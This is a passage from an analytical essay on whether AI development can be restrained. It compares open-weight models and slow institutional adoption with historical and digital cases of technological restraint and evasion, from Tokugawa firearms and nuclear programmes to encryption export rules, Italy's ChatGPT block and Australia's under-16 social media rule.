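Open-weight models come between the two. Their developers publish the numerical values that a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt it. Cottier, You and colleagues (2024) found in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* that the best open models had reached the benchmark scores of the best closed ones after 5 to 22 months. Epoch AI, the research group behind that study, later estimated that the average lag was about three months in 2025. The lag varies with the measure and the latest releases, but it has been short enough that a capability confined to a few companies one year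 may be on thousands of private machines the next.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published, which is Joy's point about copying. But someone must first train it. Meta used more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, and it could do so because it was already one of the richest companies in the world. If the developers of open models stopped training new ones, users could still improve the old ones cheaply, but they would find it hard to train a successor on that scale. This would become easier as better methods reduced the computing power needed.

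So the claim that AI advances through many small acts is largely true of its use, but mostly wrong about the development of frontier models. Users still matter to that development because investors hope that users' subscriptions and their employers' contracts will repay the cost. But only a few people must agree before the next large training run goes ahead. That makes restraint more feasible than it was during the spread of the personal computer, which had hundreds of manufacturers. Those few people may not want restraint, though, or be able to agree on it if they did.

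### Institutions that slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will spread slowly even if nobody tries to restrain it. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Laboratories can invent methods quickly, but changing how people and organisations work depends on training, law, liability and habit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades.

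Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned the building so that each machine had its own motor and stood where the work required it, and after workers and managers adapted. This took about forty years. In Hughes's terms, the momentum of the old system held back the new one. Premise 3 therefore supports the argument less than it first appears to, because most of the world's capital, skills and habits are tied to ways of working that do not use AI.

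Narayanan and Kapoor also think that dangerous mistakes limit the speed of adoption. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After such an experience, organisations tend to test the next program more carefully, and regulators may require them to.

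The statistics on early use can support either side. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images. This was a faster start than that of the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these people used it rarely, so it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. They add that trying a free chatbot is much easier than buying a computer was in the 1980s. Both points are fair, but the figures date from the technology's second year, and it has improved a great deal since.

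The best reply, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, is that employees do not have to wait for their institutions to adopt AI. A doctor or a programmer can use a chatbot at work without anyone's approval, and many do. Factories had to be rebuilt for electricity, but chatbots run on computers and networks that offices already own. More capable chatbots may need less reorganisation because they can adapt to existing procedures. Organisations that adapt sooner may also force their competitors to follow.

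Their more serious objection is that an AI company can use its own models for research as soon as they work, without approval from a hospital committee or licensing board. If those models speed up the research, capability could advance rapidly while the rest of the economy hardly changes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research would accelerate that much, because it also depends on slow experiments and feedback from real use.

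Institutional inertia therefore slows the effects of AI much more than it slows progress at the frontier, which it can affect only through funding. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres needs customers within a few years, before the chips are out of date. If hospitals, banks and schools take twenty years to reorganise, much of that revenue will come too late, and investors may refuse to pay for the next generation. But they may also keep paying for a long time, as railway investors did, because each expects the gains to go to whoever is ahead when the customers arrive.

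## Historical cases of restraint outside computing

Milner and Solstad's data leave out technologies that people abandoned or never built. Two researchers have collected such cases as evidence against the belief that technology is inevitable. Matthijs Maas, who works on AI law and governance, gives a long list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) gives a shorter one, limited to technologies that she guesses are valuable and that people have held back over safety or ethics.

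### Delays and abandoned projects

Maas's list includes both delays and outright abandonment. He sorts the delays by cause:

| Cause of delay | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the opportunity | People wove cloth for five thousand years before the flying shuttle of 1733 |
| Inventors and investors were unsure of the law | English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries, wrongly believing that Parliament had banned them |
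| Buyers had cultural preferences | Americans turned from electric cars to petrol cars |
| A government decided against it | Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years |
| Officials fought each other | Infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles |
| Earlier choices drew money elsewhere | Early AI funding went to other methods than neural networks |

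Most of these delays were not deliberate. Nobody tried to hold back the flying shuttle, a device that carries thread across a loom. Grace gives a similar example from medicine. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. The example suggests that a very useful step can go untaken for years, but it doesn't show that people can cause such a delay on purpose.

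The abandoned projects are closer to deliberate restraint. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War. Maas also includes OGAS, a Soviet plan for a national computer network. Grace adds human cloning, which countries have barely pursued even though they have no explicit agreement to avoid it.

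Maas suspects that his list of cases is too short. People remember dangerous weapons and failed arms control better than weapons that nobody built, and some governments may have rejected ideas without leaving a public record. He also thinks that people misread the cases they know about. When a state gives up a powerful technology because of its risks, they tend to assume that the technology would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had.

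Historians can also overestimate how often restraint has worked. An abandoned project's supporters have reason to exaggerate its promise, and historians may rely on what they wrote. Failed attempts at restraint can go unrecorded too, as when a scientist quietly drops a dangerous experiment and someone elsewhere does it the next year. There may well be more cases of restraint than Maas found, but we can't infer from this how often attempts at restraint succeed.

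### Restraint or poor performance

Many of the cases may have more to do with cost or poor performance than with restraint, but it can be hard to tell, as the electric car shows. According to Maas, electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, but declined because petrol cars seemed more masculine and appealed to people who wanted to go touring. Some readers objected that a simpler explanation is that early batteries stored too little energy to compete with petrol. By one rough estimate, the energy batteries can store for their size rose fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Others replied that batteries might have improved sooner if buyers had kept paying for them, and that the desire for long journeys was partly cultural.

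Batteries were probably the main reason buyers gave up electric cars, because a driver who wanted to cross the country needed range regardless of his views on masculinity. Even if Maas is right, this is not a case of restraint, because buyers chose another car they liked better and were not trying to prevent harm.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts only if someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. The group has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering (here, cooling the planet by putting particles in the upper atmosphere) and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion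 to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and that the lack of challenge trials for covid-19 vaccines had a one-time cost of a similar amount and led to 100,000 to a million deaths.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, considers the main weakness of these cases to be that it is unclear who would have received the money. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier saves many lives, but its maker may sell about as many doses either way. Premise 2 of the momentum argument concerns the gain to the person who acts. If a technology benefits the public but nobody in particular, the argument gives no reason to expect anyone to pursue it, so the technology's absence is weak evidence against the argument.

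Nuclear power is a better counterexample, because utilities and their customers could have captured part of the benefit. Korzekwa reports that American safety rules made plants ten times as expensive to build. The cost of new plants had been falling as more opened, but it rose from about 1970 because companies built fewer plants and tried fewer designs. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that countries building plants today still use designs from before 1970. If regulation was the main reason for the slowdown, a few countries' rules held back the technology almost everywhere.

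### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that after 1637 the Japanese stopped using guns for over 200 years. He offered this as a model for controlling nuclear weapons, and many writers on disarmament have repeated the story.

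Historians of Japan reject the claim that the country gave up guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their research. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to surrender their weapons, including guns. But the order's main purpose was to distinguish warriors from everyone else, and its second article mentioned only swords. Officials continued to let peasants keep guns for shooting boar, deer and other animals that damaged crops.

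Local records show that villagers in the main parts of Japan's Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200. After a major uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

The Japanese did restrain the use of guns against people. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to annihilate any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also informally understood that neither would shoot at the other, and rebels usually fired guns only as signals. Villages did most of the checking. They registered guns with the domain and decided who could have one, and in one case they took a gun from a man they considered selfish and gave it to someone they trusted. The system worked reasonably well until the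 nineteenth century, when more people lost their land and some became outlaws with illegal guns.

Japanese guns also changed little in this period. Most were still matchlocks, fired by a burning cord, when American warships arrived in 1853. But Japan had no foreign wars and few internal ones, so it had little reason to improve its guns, and its lords bought modern rifles soon after the threat appeared. The case therefore shows people limiting their use of a technology for two centuries, under unusual conditions. Maas's entry for a 250-year firearms ban probably doesn't belong on his list.

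### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

According to Maas, between 31 and 38 countries seriously considered developing nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them today, so roughly three-quarters ended up without them. Governments that wanted a bomb usually sought protection from an enemy or prestige. These benefits can't be measured in money, but several governments spent large sums pursuing them.

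Countries have given up nuclear weapons programmes for different reasons. Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s, partly because of cost and public opposition. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from the United States, on which they depended for their defence. Their restraint therefore depended on the United States keeping its own weapons and offering them protection. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the threats on its borders receded and its political system changed.

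Limits on nuclear weapons are easier to verify than limits in most fields, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, specialised plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for these materials. They confirmed that South Africa had destroyed its bombs, but did not discover a large secret programme in Iraq until after the 1991 war. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

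Restraint has limited the number of nuclear powers without eliminating the weapons. AI Impacts suggests that it may also have limited their quality. India, Pakistan and North Korea seem to have roughly the capabilities that the United States and the Soviet Union had in the 1940s and 1950s, and the largest nuclear explosion was in 1961. But military planners had little use for larger bombs once their missiles became accurate, so test-ban treaties may be only part of the explanation.

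### Gene splicing and human embryos

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. It could lead to new drugs and new knowledge, but some of its inventors feared that they might create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments. Researchers met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced this moratorium with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and ruled out a few.

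The moratorium lasted about seven months. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of their grants in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982, bacteria with a human gene were producing insulin for sale. Scientists gave up little by waiting, since they expected to resume soon, and most worked in known laboratories that depended on public money. The case is good evidence that a profession can slow and steer its own work for a short time, but it has little bearing on whether the same people would have accepted a long ban.

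Germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants inherit, has met much more lasting resistance. Grace calls human genetic manipulation a technology that could make countries more competitive but that hardly anyone pursues. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

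The checks on his work failed, because the twins had already been born when the world found out. But the country that supposedly had most to gain punished him, and no clinic has openly followed him. The temptation may be smaller than Grace suggests, because most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can avoid passing it on by testing embryos instead of editing them. Precise editing has been practical only since about 2012, so this restraint has faced a real test for much less time than the ethical objections have existed.

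### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited states from developing or stockpiling them. No state now openly runs a programme. The convention has no inspectors, and states have never agreed how to check one another's laboratories, where vaccine research can look much like weapons research.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. The violation lasted about twenty years, so an agreement that depended on quick detection would have failed.

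Yet the convention survived, and the United States did not resume its programme. One likely reason is that the weapons were not very useful to it. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, and a country with nuclear weapons already had a more reliable way to threaten mass death. Grace allows that such weapons may be absent because they "just aren't useful". The Soviet programme is evidence against this explanation, because its leaders evidently valued the weapons highly. Other states' restraint probably owed something to both moral aversion and low military value, but how much each contributed can't be determined from the historical record.

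In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing can require quick detection. The convention has lasted without it, perhaps because most governments would have had little reason to race even if they had known about the cheating.

### Britain's bans on machines and emigrants

Britain tried for over a century to keep its industrial technology at home. From 1695, Parliament passed laws against exporting textile machinery and, later, equipment for metalworking, glassblowing, pottery and other trades. From 1718, it also restricted the emigration of skilled workers who could build and run the machines. Foreign manufacturers would pay well for both the machines and the workers.

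Customs officers enforced the bans. The Gazette announced that an officer who seized tools would get half the proceeds of their sale, and that a captain who knowingly carried them would forfeit £100. But workers could carry the essential knowledge in their heads. Samuel Slater left England in 1789 having memorized the design of Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machinery, and a successful mill was running in Rhode Island within two years.

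Emigrants also lied. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) quotes a letter by Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools. Local customs officers asked how he could have left England without swearing a false oath. He answered with a line of satirical verse that blames the oath on whoever imposes it. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

The law also had opponents at home. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, part of his 1832 book, that the ban sacrificed the makers of machines to the manufacturers who used them. Jeremy concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament let workers leave freely from 1824 and ended the restrictions on machinery in 1843.

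Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, take this as evidence that governments can't hold back technologies that offer very large economic gains. The bans failed to stop the technology from spreading, but they may have slowed it, because even a law that many people evade can make evasion harder. Belgium began to industrialise in the 1820s, France after 1830 and Germany after 1850. British workers went to the Continent in much larger numbers once they could leave legally, but by then Europe was also at peace and its demand for skilled workers was growing.

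The British laws were meant to preserve a national advantage. British manufacturers kept using the machines as fast as they could, and no foreign government had any reason to help enforce the bans. The laws resemble today's export controls on chipmaking machines more than a joint agreement to go slowly, though a modern chip factory depends on far more knowledge than one emigrant could remember.

### Comparing the cases

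| Case | Who wanted the technology | Its value to them | Who restrained it | How they checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Farmers, hunters, warriors | High for hunting, low for fighting in peacetime | Central rulers, lords and villages | Registration and village decisions | Limits on use for about two centuries, no general ban |
| Nuclear weapons programmes | Governments facing enemies or seeking prestige | High for some, lower for those with protection | Governments themselves, allies, treaty members | Inspection of materials and plants | Most programmes ended, but nine states have weapons |
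| Recombinant DNA | Biologists and drug companies | High | Biologists, then funding agencies | Professional oversight and grant conditions | Pause of seven months, then rules that loosened |
| Germline editing | A few scientists and some parents | Probably modest so far | Scientists, ethics committees, national laws | Weak checks before the event, punishment after it | Very little use so far, one known violation |
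| Biological weapons | Some military planners | Disputed | Governments and a treaty | No international inspection | No open programmes since 1972, but a large secret one |
| British machinery and skills | Foreign manufacturers, emigrants, machine makers | Very high | Parliament and customs officers | Searches, fines and rewards | Widespread evasion, repeal in 1824 and 1843 |

The success of restraint seems to have depended more on how valuable the technology was to people who could evade the rules than on how strictly anyone checked. British officers searched ships and had money at stake, while nobody inspected laboratories for biological weapons, yet the British bans failed more completely. Where such people had much to gain, restraint was brief, as with recombinant DNA, or they got around it, as with British machinery. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because some states gave up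 weapons they badly wanted, but many of them received protection in return, and the materials were hard to make and hide.

Restraint also tended to last when the people best able to break the rule supported it. A Japanese village that registered its guns had an interest in keeping them away from troublesome neighbours, and geneticists who edited embryos would have risked their careers. In Britain, by contrast, the skilled workers and machine makers had the most to gain from breaking the law.

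Such norms can also break down. For years, climate scientists avoided the subject of geoengineering. According to Korzekwa, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years. A small community can maintain a restriction with little effort, but one respected member may be able to end it.

Maas names three features that seem to have helped states and companies hold back on their own: long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He finds all three absent or weaker in AI, and adds that AI lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible. The lack of profitable intermediate steps is probably the most important of the three. A half-built nuclear bomb earns nothing, so cancelling it loses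 a government no income, while an AI company can sell each model to fund the next. Maas wrote in August 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so his view of public aversion may be out of date.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect restraint of AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy, because the economic and military rewards of AI are so large. If so, governments might keep the number of developers small but not reduce it to zero. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm one developer could do. Korzekwa points out that the risk from nuclear power stations grows roughly with their number, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. He also expects a forbidden training run to be harder for inspectors to recognise than a nuclear plant under construction, since a data centre that trains AI may look much like one that updates a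 search engine. Proposals such as *The Closing Window* (2026) would therefore put large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres.

### Evidence from selected cases

AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and then chose promising examples. This is a reasonable way to learn how restraint happens. One case that withstands scrutiny is also enough to refute the strong claim that people never give up a technology from which they could gain. South Africa is such a case, because it gave up nuclear bombs that it had already built and so knew it could make.

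Collecting cases of successful restraint cannot show how often restraint works. Forty genuine cases would mean a success rate of 80 per cent if people had seriously tried to hold back 50 technologies, but only 1 per cent if they had tried with 4,000. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to list technologies that people had both wanted and feared, without knowing what became of them. Researchers have done this for independent discovery, but not for restraint.

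The list of nuclear programmes comes closest, because it includes countries that built a bomb as well as those that gave up. But the countries did not decide independently. The same two superpowers pressed many of the governments to stop and protected some of them, so the fact that three-quarters stopped may reflect one international order more than a general tendency towards restraint.

AI Impacts notes that most of the historical evidence for worldwide pauses concerns periods of about 50 years. That is long enough to be useful to someone who wants a few decades to make a technology safer, but we can't learn much from it about a permanent ban.

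## Laws and bans that limited digital technology

Britain could not stop emigrants from memorizing a machine's design and carrying it abroad, and a program is even easier to move. But much information technology is harder to copy. A chatbot runs on its owner's computers, a pupil's phone is a physical object, and a national network needs a national budget. States have tried to limit all three, and their attempts can help test whether restraint depends more on which technology a rule restricts or on how badly people want that technology.

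### A network without a budget

In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a computer network to help run the Soviet planned economy. Under the plan, which became OGAS, up to 20,000 local computing centres would send data through regional centres to Moscow. Glushkov put the cost at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and promised a return several times as large.

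In October 1970 the Politburo considered the plan for a network of computing centres, the historian Benjamin Peters writes in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, spoke against it. He preferred simpler uses for computers, such as timing the lights and music in hen houses so that the hens laid more eggs. His ministry also stood to lose influence to the statistical office, a rival that hoped to run the network. The Politburo funded computing centres but not the network to connect them, and the ministries went on to build hundreds of systems that could not exchange data.

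Nobody evaded this decision, because nobody else in the country could buy the computers and lay the lines. But the decision had little to do with caution, and Glushkov's network might have failed anyway. Programmers at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow connected the Soviet Union to foreign networks in 1990, using methods developed abroad, so the refusal delayed networking by two decades at most.

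The United States also dropped a state computing project, DARPA's ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to develop "machines that think" (Verfassungsblog). The agency ended it in the early 1990s and moved the money to applied work such as modelling nuclear explosions. AI research continued with other funding. A state can easily stop a project it pays for, but others remain free to pursue the same goal.

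### Encryption

For most of the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could sell it at home but needed a licence to export it, and officials rarely approved mass-market software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations to find a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible values. The 128-bit keys that Netscape offered its American customers have 2⁸⁸ times as many values, far too many for anyone to try.

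The rule worked on Netscape and Microsoft, which made weaker versions of their browsers for foreigners. It did not stop the spread of PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail that Phil Zimmermann wrote in 1991. Copies reached other countries almost as soon as it was on the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges. Supporters also printed the program's source code as a book, because books did not need a licence, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later edition and rebuilt the program from it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Foreign firms would have made some of these without the American rule, but a buyer who wanted strong encryption could clearly get it outside the United States.

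The Clinton administration also tried to steer technology when it proposed the Clipper chip in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, and two government agencies would each hold half of a key that could unlock them. Police with a warrant could obtain both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze of Bell Laboratories showed that a user could forge the data that identified the chip's key, because only a 16-bit checksum protected it and a computer could try all 65,536 possibilities. The user would then have strong encryption that the police could not unlock. Few people outside the government bought Clipper telephones anyway, and the administration abandoned the chip within about three years.

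Export restrictions on encryption were relaxed in January 2000, and companies could then export most mass-market products. The software industry had complained for years that the restrictions cost it sales. They probably also left many foreigners with weak encryption, because most people use whatever their browser provides, but nobody measured how many. The restrictions continued to affect software design long after 2000. In 2015 security researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

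### Playtime in China

In November 2019 China limited players under 18 to an hour and a half of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 it restricted them to playing only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, which cut the allowance for an ordinary week from ten and a half hours to three. Game companies had to identify minors and enforce the limits.

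*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) used records of seven billion hours of play from Unity, whose software many smaller developers use. It compared the 11 weeks before each rule with the 11 weeks after, and defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week.

| Rule | Heavy play before | Heavy play after | Weekly hours per account before | Weekly hours per account after |
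|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.77% | 0.88% | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| 2021 | 0.44% | 0.59% | 1.29 | 1.51 |

Heavy play rose slightly after the 2019 rule, and it rose more over the same weeks in Belgium, Poland, Russia and several other countries. A comparison with players elsewhere in East Asia found no significant effect either. Heavy play also did not fall in a separate sample of 10,000 players followed over time.

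The study's main weakness, which Zendle and colleagues acknowledge, is that the records do not include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors' share was similar in the Unity data, total playtime would have fallen by only about 6 per cent even if they had all stopped playing. Average playtime changed by more than that in both periods. The researchers had also decided in advance to ignore any change smaller than a factor of two in the odds of heavy play, and a rule for so small a group was very unlikely to produce a change that large. The study is good evidence that the limits did not reduce gaming in China as a whole, but weak evidence about their effect on children.

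Tencent later reported that minors' share of playtime on its games had fallen to 0.7 per cent by September 2021. The company had an interest in reporting a low figure, and children who play on an adult's account count as adults. Zendle and colleagues mention borrowed accounts as a known loophole, along with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. They also suspect that some players moved to games from small companies that did not check ages. New installations fell from 1.40 billion to 1.30 billion after the 2019 rule, so there is no sign that children opened extra accounts in large numbers.

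### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the model. The block lasted about four weeks. Italians could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

Estimates of the block's effect on programmers have changed a good deal. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. On the first two working days of the block, Italians who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely as before to release software, but the rate then recovered. This result is based on a rare event, since only about 2 per cent of users released anything on a given day.

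A year later, the two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the block. They found no significant effect on overall output, although Italians closed fewer of the problems that users had reported in their code. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving them code with faults they could not recognise. By contrast, *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that the block lowered Italian users' productivity by 8.7 per cent. The 2024 paper is more convincing than the 2023 one because it has a larger sample and includes tests on earlier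 dates, but all these estimates are for an early chatbot over a short time.

Many Italians looked for a way round the block. Google measures searches on a scale that sets a country's busiest day at 100. On the first working day, searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than an estimate based on other European Union countries, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, hardly changed through its ordinary entry points but rose by about 9 per cent through those that are harder to detect. Many employers forbid such tools on their machines, so it was probably easier to evade the block at home than at work.

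The authority lifted the block after OpenAI gave Italians clearer information about its use of personal data, let Europeans object to the use of their data in training, and asked new Italian users to confirm their age. The block changed the service's terms within a month, but there is little sign that it reduced Italians' use of AI afterwards.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty, but a company that systematically fails to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million. In June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum fine, and according to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out*, Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September.

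The companies closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. Many of these accounts must have been duplicates or unused, since Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15. eSafety's *Early days Early Insights* (2026) reports surveys of families conducted just before or around the start of the rule and again in March and April 2026, when the sample included 803 children.

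| Measure | Before | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

A fall of 10.3 points means roughly 200,000 fewer children with accounts. But assuming that every child with an account used a platform, the share who used one without an account rose from 33.5 to 39.4 per cent, which offset more than half of the fall. The rule allows this because it forbids only accounts. Children who watch videos without an account get fewer recommendations based on past viewing and cannot post or exchange messages. The rule therefore changed how some children use social media much more than whether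 they use it.

An independent study found even less change. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* reports that researchers at the University of Newcastle followed 408 people aged 12 to 17 and published their results in The BMJ. After three months, more than 85 per cent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. They were older on average than the children in the official survey, which may be why more of them had accounts. Thorbecke's *Banning kids from social media is only half a solution* cites data from Qustodio, a maker of parental-control software, showing that its customers' children aged 10 to 12 used TikTok more than before the rule, and those aged 13 to 15 used it about as much. Qustodio's customers already restricted apps, so they are not typical families.

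All of this evidence is early. The official survey had no comparison group of similar children unaffected by the rule, and the summer holidays fell between its two rounds. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, notes that the survey found no significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, so children do not seem to have replaced social media with chatbots.

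Evasion by children only partly explains the small effect. Among children whose accounts stayed open, roughly half reported that they had never faced a request from the platform for proof of age. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that by March eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Stricter enforcement could therefore increase the effect, though critics warn that tougher age checks would make more people hand over identity documents and could push children towards less moderated sites. The rule may also not survive legal challenges. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that hearings were due in November 2026.

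Peter Malinauskas, the state premier who began the campaign for the rule, told CBS News that children would find ways around it but would use social media less than they would without a community standard. He also wants to stop children from starting to use social media, but a survey after three months provides little evidence on this because most of the children it covered had already started. eSafety plans to follow more than 4,000 children and families for two years, long enough for some of the children to reach the usual age for opening a first account while the rule is in force.

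### Facial recognition

In May 2019 San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition, and more than a dozen American cities adopted similar bans. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring police forces to run searches for them, even though such bans ought to be easy to enforce because they apply to public employees, who keep records and answer to elected councils.

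Some bans on facial recognition did not last. New Orleans banned it in 2020 but let police use it again for violent crimes in 2022, after murders rose sharply. Virginia all but banned it for local police in 2021 and allowed it under conditions a year later. It seems to have helped the New Orleans police little at first. Politico found that they requested fewer than 20 searches in roughly the first year, which led to one arrest. In 2025 The Washington Post reported that a private camera network had been sending the city's officers live alerts for two years when it recognised a wanted person, although the council had allowed only searches for particular suspects.

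Companies have also withdrawn technology they were already using. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. It had recently paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois law that requires consent to collect such data. Three years later its parent company, Meta, began testing facial recognition again to detect fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces.

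Journalists uncovered most of the known evasion through documents and interviews. The bans seem to have changed who runs the searches, but it is hard to say how much they reduced police use overall without counts of searches in similar cities with and without bans. The European Union has had a narrower ban since February 2025. Police may not identify people in real time in public places, except for certain serious purposes, but they may still search recorded images under some conditions.

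### Phones in schools

By 2026 about two-thirds of American states and more than half the world's countries had laws limiting phones in schools. The largest study so far, *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), examined a strict version of the rule, in which pupils lock their phones in magnetic pouches for the whole school day. It used sales records from Yondr, the main supplier, to identify 4,607 American public schools that had bought pouches, and compared changes in these schools with changes in similar schools that had not bought them.

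Teachers in schools that adopted phone pouches reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 per cent. Location signals from phones on school grounds fell by about 30 per cent by the third year. That figure includes adults' phones and phones that were on but idle, so the fall in students' use was probably larger. Evidently most students do not get round the pouches, though some do.

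The benefits were less clear. Suspensions rose by about 16 per cent in the first year, then returned towards their earlier level. Students' well-being fell by 0.2 standard deviations at first, but by the second year after adoption it was 0.16 above its starting point. Average test scores hardly changed, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 0.008 standard deviations. Scores rose slightly in high schools, especially in mathematics, and fell by about half as much in middle schools. Attendance and online bullying did not measurably improve.

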